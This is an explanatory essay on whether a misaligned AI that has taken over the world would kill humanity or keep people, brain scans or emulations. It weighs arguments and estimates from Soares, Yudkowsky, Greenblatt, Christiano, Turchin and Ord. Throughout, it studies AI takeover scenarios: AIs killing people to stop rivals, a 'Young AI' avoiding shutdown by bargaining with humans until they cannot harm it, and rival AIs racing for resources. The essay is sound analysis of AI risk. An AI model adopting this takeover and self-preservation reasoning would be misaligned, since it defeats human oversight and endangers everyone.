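# Why an indifferent misaligned AI might preserve or simulate human minds

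## What indifference means and why it would lead to human deaths

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often consider a case in which an AI far more capable than people gains control of the world and uses it for a purpose unrelated to humans. It might try to prove as many theorems as possible or, in the field's stock example, make as many paperclips as possible. The standard view is that people would then die, because the AI's projects would use up or wreck what they need to live. Some writers reply that such an AI could still have reasons to keep some people alive, store scans of their brains, or run copies of their minds on its computers. Judging those reasons requires knowing the assumptions behind the standard view.

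An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. A takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over civilization, against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes cases where people traded their power away to AIs that largely kept the agreement, and cases where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

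An indifferent AI is a misaligned AI that gives human survival and welfare no weight for their own sake. It could still have instrumental reasons to preserve people or to kill them, meaning reasons that come from some further goal. A carpenter who feels nothing for a ladder, for example, has an instrumental reason to keep it because it gets him onto roofs.

An indifferent AI could kill people without wishing them harm, much as people clear the forests orangutans live in because they want the land, even though most wish orangutans well. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives this comparison from the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. A malicious AI might hunt down survivors it could ignore without losing anything, or keep them alive to hurt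 them. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, and puts the chance that such a desire causes extinction after a takeover at about 4%.

An AI might care slightly about human survival and be willing to spend a minute share of its resources on it. That share could be enough to save people if saving them takes few resources. The argument for extinction is about an AI that doesn't care about human survival at all.

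### The argument for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) collected arguments that had circulated for years. The starting point is Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else."

An AI could burn the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, and use the energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he did not recheck, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That is a small gain, but the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies beyond the reach of any probe, so even a slightly earlier launch would let the AI reach a few more. The rest of the solar system holds vastly more energy, but Soares answers that the AI could take that energy without leaving Earth alone. If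 the biosphere contains more energy than extracting it uses, a completely indifferent AI would burn it too.

The Sun is a larger source of energy than Earth. An AI that wanted most of the Sun's output could surround it with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would freeze even if no machine touched it. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of the energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but the size of his fortune gives him no reason to hand over the money. Likewise, an AI that could easily spare the sunlight would do so only if something in its goals gave it a reason to keep people alive.

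It is uncertain how soon Earth would lose its sunlight. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that even a very powerful AI might need centuries to consume a star. In that case, people alive at the takeover could die of old age before the loss of sunlight ended the species.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate, and that this more ordinary danger is more important and easier to believe. Greenblatt also treats industrial expansion as the main route to extinction. Enough machinery could boil the oceans. The AI might also strip the biosphere for material, kill people who are mildly in the way, or take the planet apart. The argument from industrial growth is the strongest part of the case because it requires only fast growth by an AI that doesn't limit the damage, without a shell around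 the Sun or technology for turning bodies into fuel.

Soares adds that an AI might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if humans alone could not. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than hardening every piece of infrastructure against whatever they build next, or monitoring clever opponents who are trying to evade surveillance. Commenters objected that an AI could confiscate the computer chips, or assign several superintelligent guards to each person using few of its resources. Christiano thinks killing might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that the advantage would be negligible for a very powerful one. So this motive probably matters most during the takeover and soon after it.

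An AI might find people too useful to destroy, as farmers do cows. Soares replies that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet rearrange the matter in a cow into something more valuable. Cultured meat may change that, and the herds could then collapse. Usefulness protects an animal only until its owner finds a better use for the same materials, and an AI that could rearrange atoms at will could build itself a better trading partner than a human. Horse numbers fell steeply after the car arrived, and the horses that remain are there because some people like having them around.

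Yudkowsky uses the example of horses to argue that comparative advantage would not keep humans alive. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently. The principle assumes that both parties continue to exist. It does not guarantee that a horse's labour is worth as much as its hay, or that what people could make with their share of sunlight is worth more to the AI than the sunlight itself.

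One commenter offered ants as a counterexample. People find ants annoying and do not trade with them, yet nobody exterminates them all, because the effort would exceed the benefit. This reasoning applies to an AI that is short of machines and attention, but an AI that could build more of both would not stay short for long. Ants also survive because human industry happens to leave them places to live, whereas people would have nowhere to live if industry reached the scale that Greenblatt describes.

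### What the argument proves

If an AI holds all power, has a goal that more resources always help it achieve, gives human survival no weight, and has no outside incentive to keep people alive, then people die.

The argument assumes that the AI would keep wanting more resources, but it might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would consider that a failure and build another AI. He adds that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, it will keep seeking energy as long as one of them always benefits from a little more.

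Given that appetite, the inference is not very controversial. Greenblatt accepts that everyone dies if AIs neither care about people nor face external incentives to keep them alive. But he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at only about 25%, mostly because he doubts that those conditions would hold. Averaged across the possible outcomes, he expects roughly half of all people to die. Soares told commenters several times that the post explains only why an utterly indifferent AI would kill, and that the claim that AIs will not care at all needs its own argument. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, he kept that condition, saying that people tend to die as a side effect if the AIs do not care about them at all.

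"No outside incentive" is also slightly too weak a condition, because an AI might want people for its own research even if nobody outside offered it anything. The argument depends on the premise that no instrumental reason for keeping people outweighs the gain from destroying them, and people who argue for preservation dispute this premise. One commenter complained that Soares had left out the value of humans for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. The essay *why asi might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned superintelligence could have instrumental reasons to preserve humanity, provided it takes seriously the possibility of future observers such as aliens, their AIs or the operators of a simulation.

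Others deny that an AI would have any such use for people. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, technologically mature AIs have no instrumental use for humanity's future. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their book's online supplement, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

### What an AI could keep

An AI with some reason to preserve people would not have to keep them living as they do now. This table lists possible forms of preservation, from a whole inhabited planet to a data file, starting with those that would take the most resources.

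| Form | What the AI keeps | Is anyone alive? | Is anyone conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | A population and a livable planet | Yes | Yes |
| People in a closed habitat | Some or all people, in a shelter or space station | Yes | Yes |
| Running emulations | Running computer models of particular brains that reproduce their mental processes | Not biologically | Yes, if the right computation is enough for consciousness |
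| Stored scans | Records of brain structure, detailed enough to run later | No | Not unless someone runs them |
| Predictive models | Systems that forecast what a person would do without reproducing the brain's workings | No | Probably not, though very detailed models blur the line |
| Bare records | Genomes, texts and other historical data | No | No |

Greenblatt ranks the top half of the options, and notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing them in a shelter. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), a plea addressed to the machine, extends the ranking downward. Keeping the whole Earth would require the AI to give up the most resources, because the planet holds about as much mass as the other rocky planets combined and would make attractive building material. A modest space base would keep a small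 group alive, and a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold the information about humanity. Turchin also asks that an AI which must kill people do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. A frozen brain belongs with the stored scans because it has no experiences now but someone might revive it. A genome preserves less, because someone could use it to grow a new human but not to bring back the person who carried it.

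An AI could therefore have a reason to keep something of humanity without having a reason to keep anyone alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued its own history could keep human brains "in amber", or a digital file recording how people's atoms used to be arranged. They allow that it might occasionally run emulations in a controlled setting, and they expect most such outcomes to be unhappy. An AI that kept people alive might also change them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page about the hope that AIs will conserve people as people conserve nature, they imagine an AI that preserves humans but edits out music or loneliness, much as people might redesign a parasite to hurt its host less.

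### Whether an uploaded person has died

Emulations complicate estimates of how many people an AI would kill. Suppose an AI destroys every human body, scans the brains as it does so, and runs the scans years later. Soares would call this death. He finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but says that people who ask why the AI would kill them are wondering whether it would leave them alone, not whether they would end up in an alien zoo. He also doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces humanity with an optimized imitation. The supplement to the book remarks drily that the digital humans in the zoo can debate, if they like, whether it was "technically true" that everyone died.

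Greenblatt counts an upload (a digitized, running copy of someone's brain) as a death only if the person did not consent to it and would object on reflection, whether to the upload itself or to what happens afterward. Extinction then means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover, even if an AI later simulates humans unconnected to those now living.

A forecast in the comments under Soares's post uses a narrower definition of killing. It excludes cases where the AI freezes everyone's brains and later revives them, and cases where everyone lives out a normal lifespan and human civilization then ends. The second case would seem to count as extinction under Greenblatt's 300-year limit.

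Some of this dispute is about wording, but the wording affects what the public understands. One commenter argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so a confident forecast of death misleads them if survival in some form is likely. Soares replied that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet still warn their friends of lethal dangers without adding a caveat about it.

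Two of the disagreements are about more than wording. One is whether a running emulation is the person whose brain the AI scanned or someone new with the same memories. The other is whether forcing a person into that state is as bad as killing them, even if they do continue. Greenblatt's test avoids having to settle the identity question by deferring to each person's own considered judgement. Oddly, if one machine scans two people on the same afternoon and both emulations run equally well, by this test one of them may have died and the other not. Published estimates of deaths after a takeover are hard to compare because they can also differ on what counts as death. If an AI uploaded everyone without asking and then treated them well, the death toll could be all of humanity or hardly anybody, depending on the definition used.

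## What keeping humans would cost and how small a reason would be enough

An AI that doesn't care about people would still keep them if it expected to gain more than it lost by doing so. Measure both as shares of all the resources the AI could ever reach. Let C be the share it loses by keeping humans, V the share it gains if they turn out to be useful, and p the probability that they do. The AI keeps humans if p × V is greater than C. For example, if it sees a one-in-a-million chance that humans will someday be worth a thousandth of those resources, it will keep them if C is less than a billionth. A small preference for human survival can be included in the same calculation as a gain with p = 1.

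Turchin does a version of this sum in his plea to future AIs. He adds up the possible benefits of keeping humans: pleasing whoever runs the simulation (if the AI is in one), honoring deals with agents it cannot contact, and any other practical use of humans. He then subtracts the value of ending the danger humans pose and of using their atoms and habitat. For humans to survive, the total must stay above zero for as long as the AI exists, since killing everyone is irreversible. Turchin puts the value of humans at 1% or more of the AI's total resources. That is about a billion times his own estimate of the cost, but he gives almost no argument for the 1%. His argument is stronger if the cost is so low that a far smaller benefit would be enough.

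This kind of calculation works only if the AI takes very small probabilities seriously. Turchin admits that an AI might ignore all unlikely, high-value prospects so that nobody could manipulate it by inventing them. It might also find that they are cancelled out by the small chance that humans will one day rebel. He answers that an AI can still kill people later if it spares them now, but it can't undo killing them. This is a good reason to wait if waiting takes almost no resources. It is a weaker reason to keep people alive, because a stored scan would leave many of the same options open.

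The AI would therefore weigh the benefits of each form of preservation separately against the resources it requires. If scans give it most of what it wants from humans, it will keep living people too only if they offer something more that justifies the additional resources.

### Matter and sunlight

Turchin allows 10 tons of material for each person in a space habitat. He puts the International Space Station at 300 tons for six people, or 50 tons each, so he assumes that an AI could build with about a fifth as much material per person. Housing everyone alive would then take roughly 100 billion tons. Earth has 60 billion times that mass and makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, so the habitat would use about 1 part in 10¹¹ of that matter.

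An AI that kept expanding would have much more than the inner solar system. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a civilization starting from Earth today could affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An AI that gave humans the whole Sun forever would lose at most one star in 10²¹. Giving them only the sunlight that reaches Earth would be a far smaller loss. Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the roughly 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts given out by all the galaxies within reach.

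In the long run, then, sparing even a whole planet would take almost none of an AI's resources. But a new AI has only the solar system to build with, and might want Earth for its material. Turchin points out, though, that Earth's gravity makes it hard to lift anything into space, so the AI might do better to mine asteroids.

These figures cover only people. As one commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay points out, an AI that cared as much about whales or chimpanzees as about humans would need more resources, because it would have to understand and maintain whole ecosystems.

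### Delay

The AI would probably lose more from delay than from the materials it uses on humans. Building shelters, moving people into them or limiting its factories to keep the oceans from boiling would delay its probes, so they would reach fewer galaxies. Ord calculates that each year of delay shrinks the volume a civilization could affect by about 1 part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies.

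A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. Ord, writing about human civilization, concludes that it has little reason to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by 1 part in 5 billion. He made the same point in *The precipice* (2020), arguing that the relative loss matters more than the number of galaxies. The percentages are roughly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, but they depend on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

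Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. In the comments, he suggests that the AI could build at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moves people inside, and then carry on. If the AI also wanted to leave Earth intact, and did more of its building in space, he expects a delay of under three years and probably under one. Christiano also thinks keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He adds that the delay would be hours or days on the view of Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect AI to advance much faster.

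Ord's rate of loss converts these delays into shares of everything the AI could reach:

| Delay | Share lost | Galaxies lost, on average | What the AI might do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | less than a hundredth | Move people very quickly, with advanced technology |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | a quarter | Move everyone into shelters |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 | Move everyone slowly, or spare Earth |
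| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 | Spare Earth, on Greenblatt's upper estimate |

Greenblatt estimates that sparing Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, which agrees with Ord's rate for any delay under five years. For keeping people only as uploads, he suggests something nearer a trillionth. At Ord's rate, that allows for less than two days of delay, which seems optimistic. When a commenter questioned the gap, Greenblatt replied that an AI would have to round people up and scan them before they died, which would delay it about as long as putting them in shelters. If he is right, uploading everyone saves the AI very little at the start.

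### Scans and emulations

How much an AI would have to store depends on how much detail a scan needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) considers scans fine enough to trace the connections between neurons. Dividing a human brain into cubes 10 nanometres across gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes, or 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes of images at two bytes per cube. Existing software can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction. Depending on the compression, one person's scan would take between 10¹⁵ bytes (a petabyte) and 10²⁰ bytes (100 exabytes), before any backup copies.

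Scans of eight billion people would take between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁹ bytes. Even the low figure is 500 times the world's total digital storage in 2025, which was about 1.6 × 10²² bytes. An AI with mature technology could still store them easily. Turchin supposes that a few milligrams of advanced hardware could hold exabytes of data. At one exabyte per milligram, everyone's scans would weigh between 8 kilograms and 800 tons. That is much more than the few milligrams he sets aside for information about humanity, but tiny compared with a habitat of 100 billion tons.

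Making the scans would be harder than storing them. Today, technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to image one mouse brain, and a human brain is more than two thousand times larger. An AI in a hurry could preserve the brains first and scan them later, when it had machines to spare. Nobody yet knows which molecular details a scan must record before someone could run it, so estimates of the scans' size may be too low.

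Unlike a stored scan, an emulation needs a computer for as long as it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which estimated that emulating one human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. The range is so wide because researchers still don't know how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Existing supercomputers exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second, and one research group has used 14,000 graphics chips to run a highly simplified model on the scale of a human brain.

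*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much computing it would take to simulate all of human history, which Big Think reports as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, according to a passage quoted in *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on Bostrom's argument. At that speed, it could simulate all of human history in a millionth of a second or less.

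Bostrom's estimate assumes that running a brain takes fairly little computation. It allows less than 10¹⁶ operations for each second of one person's life, if about 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each. If a faithful emulation needs 10³⁰ instead, the planet-sized computer would take about five years to simulate human history. It could still run all eight billion people now alive, at normal speed, with less than 1% of its capacity. An AI spread over billions of galaxies could do that even under the most computationally demanding assumption anyone has made.

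### Whether a tiny share is a small price

Christiano thinks an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. For comparison, he notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that even a slight preference for or against people would therefore outweigh the AI's gain from those extra resources.

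This comparison has the same form as Yudkowsky's about asking Bernard Arnault for $77. Both writers agree that keeping humans would take a trivial share of the AI's resources, but they disagree about whether the AI would want to give up even that much. A weakness of Christiano's version is that humanity is eight billion people with different interests, and only one of them has to spend $100 on something odd. A single AI might have fewer stray interests, although Christiano expects most minds to have messy ones.

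A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argues that an AI could care slightly about humans without devoting even a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with humans in it and still prefer one more galaxy to the survival of Earth. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, and each could hold a great deal of whatever the AI wants most.

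Another reader's example, meant to show how slight caring could save people, describes an AI that would delay its expansion by only about fourteen minutes to spare them. The AI loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it uses for itself. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. The reader expects it to slow its expansion because people's lives are worth far more to it than the solar system. But delay loses it three galaxies a year, so even a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, which is something like 25 billion stars.

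One of Greenblatt's commenters allows each person about 8 tons of matter, close to the 10 tons in Turchin's habitat, and estimates that the best possible computer could use it to perform about 10³⁹ operations for every second that the person stays alive. All of today's computers would need 3 billion years to do as many. The commenter concludes that no AI would keep people in biological form, whereas Turchin thinks keeping them alive would take too few resources to make killing them worthwhile.

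Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever the AI has. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, but humans have other kinds of motives. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy, or to kill aliens for their resources when sparing them would mean giving up so little. His critics see that refusal as a human failure to grasp large numbers, and one of them argues that the same habit would badly impair an advanced AI in other tasks. That may be overstated, since an AI could follow a rule against killing those who already exist and still reason well about large numbers. Still, measuring the AI's concern for people as a trillionth of its resources works only if that concern grows with its resources.

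Some instrumental reasons avoid this difficulty because their benefit grows with the size of the AI's project. If keeping humans made the entire project a billionth more likely to succeed, the AI would gain the equivalent of 20 galaxies. That gain would outweigh the loss from several years of delay, even if the AI valued nothing except paperclips.

### When the cost stops being small

Ord's rate of loss measures only how many galaxies a delay puts out of reach, not how much an AI minds waiting. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year, as a human investor might, would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4%, some 250 million times the physical loss. Greenblatt therefore lists impatience among the reasons a small motive might fail to save people. He adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would care less about rewards that come after a long struggle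 and be more interested in accepting a deal from humans now.

A race between several AIs could make the loss even larger. Suppose two AIs are each doubling their industry every month and one pauses for a month to build shelters. It ends up half the size of its rival and may lose everything. If both paused together, neither would fall behind, and the loss would go back to a sixty-billionth. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since an AI at war might have to develop faster or seize resources from humans in order to win. Soares disagrees, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead before any long fight over resources. Another commenter on his post suggests that rival AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations.

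Turchin uses the term "Young AI" for an AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. It has not yet won, so humans could still switch it off. He estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for the AI than failing to get their atoms. If sparing people raised its chance of total defeat by one in a million, the expected loss would be 60,000 times greater than the loss from a month's delay. Human bodies are also more valuable at this stage, because they provide carbon fuel and building materials that are already within reach.

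Turchin advises the Young AI to avoid killing anyway, because attempting mass murder would provoke far more resistance. The AI could instead trade people medical treatments for what it needs until no human weapon could hurt it. Greenblatt similarly notes that successful human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. His commenters reply that coup leaders need people to govern and foreign customers to sell to, while an AI with its own robots would need neither. This objection seems fair once the robots exist, but until then an AI would depend on human workers more than any coup leader does.

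Turchin's sum has to stay positive throughout, and it is most likely to turn negative in this early period. An AI that would devote a trillionth of its resources to people after colonizing the galaxy could already have killed them in order to colonize it.

An AI might also have a small motive to preserve humans and never act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even those that need few resources, because arranging anything takes some effort. He thinks an AI already managing an enormous industrial expansion would probably do better. One of his critics adds that a long plan gives the AI many occasions to drop a weak preference in favour of a stronger one. Another suggests that the AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, and that protecting all of them would take far more resources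 than protecting humans alone.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt turns these considerations into probabilities, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over. He gives about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from possible trade with others. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail because of impatience, a race or neglect. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 85% × 80%, or roughly 70%.

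He then makes some adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on human survival, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also have no interest in rapid industrial growth. After these changes he arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds deaths from other causes:

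| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

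In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25% from extinction, for his total of 50%.

The 85% matters most to the part about industrial expansion. If the chance of a small motive were only 50%, with the same 15% failure rate, motives would protect people about 43% of the time. The reader who proposed the example with points and stars puts the chance at no more than 10–15%: about 1% for preferences left by training, 1% for deals with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. Motives would then protect people only about 10% of the time. Christiano could imagine the chance that an AI cares a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

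Greenblatt has revised his estimates more than once. In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 essay, he became somewhat more pessimistic again. In a later comment, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, assuming that the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised the chance that expansion kills over half of humanity to about 35%, but kept the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%.

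If the 35% and 75% were independent, they would combine to 84%, close to his original 85%. The chance that at least one motive exists should be lower, because the 75% comes with conditions and Greenblatt agrees that the two are correlated. If humans who had thought carefully would not bother to save strangers like themselves, that would be evidence against both kinds of motive.

Christiano thinks a takeover is about 50% likely to involve billions of deaths. His figure is close to Greenblatt's, but Greenblatt's is the average share of people who die. Christiano also reasons differently, expecting the deaths to come mainly from fighting among AIs, killings by weak AIs during the takeover, and AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival. He thinks an AI could kill people only because it didn't care about them and wanted their resources, but he considers this less likely than any of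 the other causes.

One critic of Greenblatt thinks superintelligence will most likely kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Including futures without a takeover, the critic gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. If there is a takeover, the expected death toll is about 89% of people.

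The critic's main argument is that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Societies can also hold off a disaster and then collapse suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals or an army that has been protecting civilians is defeated. A catastrophe that kills about half of humanity would have to stop at an unusual point. The critic compares this to plane crashes, which often kill nobody but, when they kill anyone, have a good chance of killing everyone.

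The argument about resistance is more persuasive, because a motive strong enough to make an AI provide shelters may be too weak to make it fight a war with restraint. Greenblatt agrees that tiny motives would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. The plane comparison is less helpful, because nobody decides how many passengers survive a crash. Greenblatt's estimate could also have two peaks, since an average of 50% does not mean he expects half of humanity to die in any particular future. The real difference is that he thinks most takeovers end with many survivors and this critic thinks very few do.

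Soares, posting as So8res, replies to Greenblatt that he expects any weak preferences about humans to become distorted, so that the AI would most want something other than people as they are now. He also doubts that Greenblatt should put such a high probability on AIs keeping backups of people to sell to aliens, because it seems to him a narrow and specific outcome. A commenter who went through the argument at length thought trade should get at most a 50% chance of preventing something like death, and an AI's own kindness at most about 25%, with a personal estimate well below that.

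Most of the gap between these forecasts comes from different judgments about how likely an AI is to care about people at all, whether its concern would grow with its resources, and how violent the takeover would be. Cosmologists can measure how fast galaxies move out of reach, but nobody has observed how an AI treats the remaining people after a takeover. Greenblatt describes his essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He also thinks that a change in expected deaths from 25% to 90% should probably not change what anyone does about the risk, because even the survivors would have lost control of their future.

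## Humans as a source of information and subjects of experiments

An AI that wants only paperclips still needs accurate beliefs about the world, and data about humans could improve them. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. Whatever an AI's final goal is, data on aliens have value to it if they might change how it builds its probes, for example by leading it to arm the probes, and no value if they couldn't.

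Humans are unusual as data because they are the only known species to have evolved intelligence, developed advanced technology and built an AI. Texts and genomes record part of that history, but brains also hold memories and skills that nobody wrote down, and these are lost for good once the brain is gone. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin et al., 2019) suggests that a future AI could recreate dead people from incomplete records and fill the gaps with random noise. The result might be a convincing person, but a researcher could learn nothing about the original from the noise.

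An AI could have reason to keep data about human minds without feeling curious about them. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and finds treasure. An AI without curiosity could notice that oddities sometimes turn out to be valuable and adopt a policy of investigating them whenever this takes little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to argue that AIs need not share human feelings, but the same policy could lead an AI to save scans of human brains if scanning took few resources.

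### Turchin's list of uses

Turchin gives his future AI readers a list of ways to use humans. The first column of this table gives his suggestions, and the other two columns are inferred from what each use would involve.

| Use | What the AI would have to keep | When the use would end |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work or sorting rubbish | Living people | When robots do it better |
| Brains as computers | Living brains | When the AI has better computers |
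| Uploads as parts of the AI's own mind, or as robot brains | Running emulations | When the AI designs better software |
| Simulating the human past | Scans, genomes and records | When the AI has learned what it wanted to know |
| Unique information in each person | Scans | Unclear |
| Something to trade with alien AIs | Scans | When no buyer is likely to appear |
| Uses that a more advanced AI might discover | Scans, perhaps some living people | When the AI has little left to learn |

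Of the uses an AI might have for humans, jobs would end soonest. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a human and a chess AI play worse together than the AI does alone, and that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often do worse than the AI alone. Turchin concedes that nanotechnology could sort rubbish with fewer resources than human workers. He imagines that an AI might eventually leave its former workers alone only because killing them would take more effort than their atoms were worth. He and his co-authors also doubt that an AI could solve scientific problems effectively by simulating people.

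Turchin adds that only an AI's creators know what they meant its goals to be, so an AI that kills them may never find out. This would matter to an AI that was unsure of its goals and wanted to get them right. An AI with a settled goal of making paperclips could keep making them even if it knew its makers had wanted something else.

The other informational uses apply to more kinds of AI, and nearly all of them could start from a brain scan. They also last longer than the use of humans as labor, because better robots can replace factory workers but not evidence about how humans came to build robots.

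### Keeping the option open

Turchin's point that an AI can't undo killing people also applies to uses for them that nobody has thought of yet. He advises an AI to postpone all irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first. He points out that working out whether humans are useful would take computation, and that a young AI could leave that work until it has a galaxy's worth of computers. He counts even a single person's death as a loss of information and urges the AI to find cures for death.

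Scanning human brains in case the data proves useful is similar to buying a financial option, where the buyer pays a small amount now for the right to make a purchase later and can let that right lapse. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will someday find a use for the data, and that this use would be worth 1,000 galaxies to it. The expected gain is then one galaxy. Storing everyone's scans would take negligible hardware, but making them might delay the AI's expansion by a month and lose it about a quarter of a galaxy. The AI would therefore gain about three-quarters of a galaxy on average, although it would most likely find no use for the scans, delete them and lose the quarter.

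The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of a use were 1 in 10,000, the expected gain would fall to a tenth of a galaxy, and scanning everyone would no longer be worth a month's delay.

Irreversibility alone doesn't give an AI enough reason to preserve humans, because every use of matter destroys something that no one can restore exactly. Each beetle and pebble also has a unique structure, and an AI that preserved them all could never build anything. Turchin does recommend keeping the whole Earth, because it might be one of the most unusual planets in the universe and the AI can't know in advance which information will turn out to be critical. His argument applies better to humans than to pebbles, since an AI has a specific reason to think that data about humans might be useful. Other civilizations may exist, and humans are the only example it has.

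### Simulating evolution and history

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, although the universe contains an enormous number of planets. One proposed explanation is a Great Filter, some step between lifeless chemistry and an interstellar civilization that almost no planet gets past.

An expanding AI would have practical reasons to find out where the Great Filter lies. It may run into rivals if civilizations are common, so it should plan its defences or prepare something to trade. If civilizations are rare, the danger may come from nature. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that a Filter in our past would be a reason to think natural disasters that sterilize planets, such as gamma-ray bursts, are more likely.

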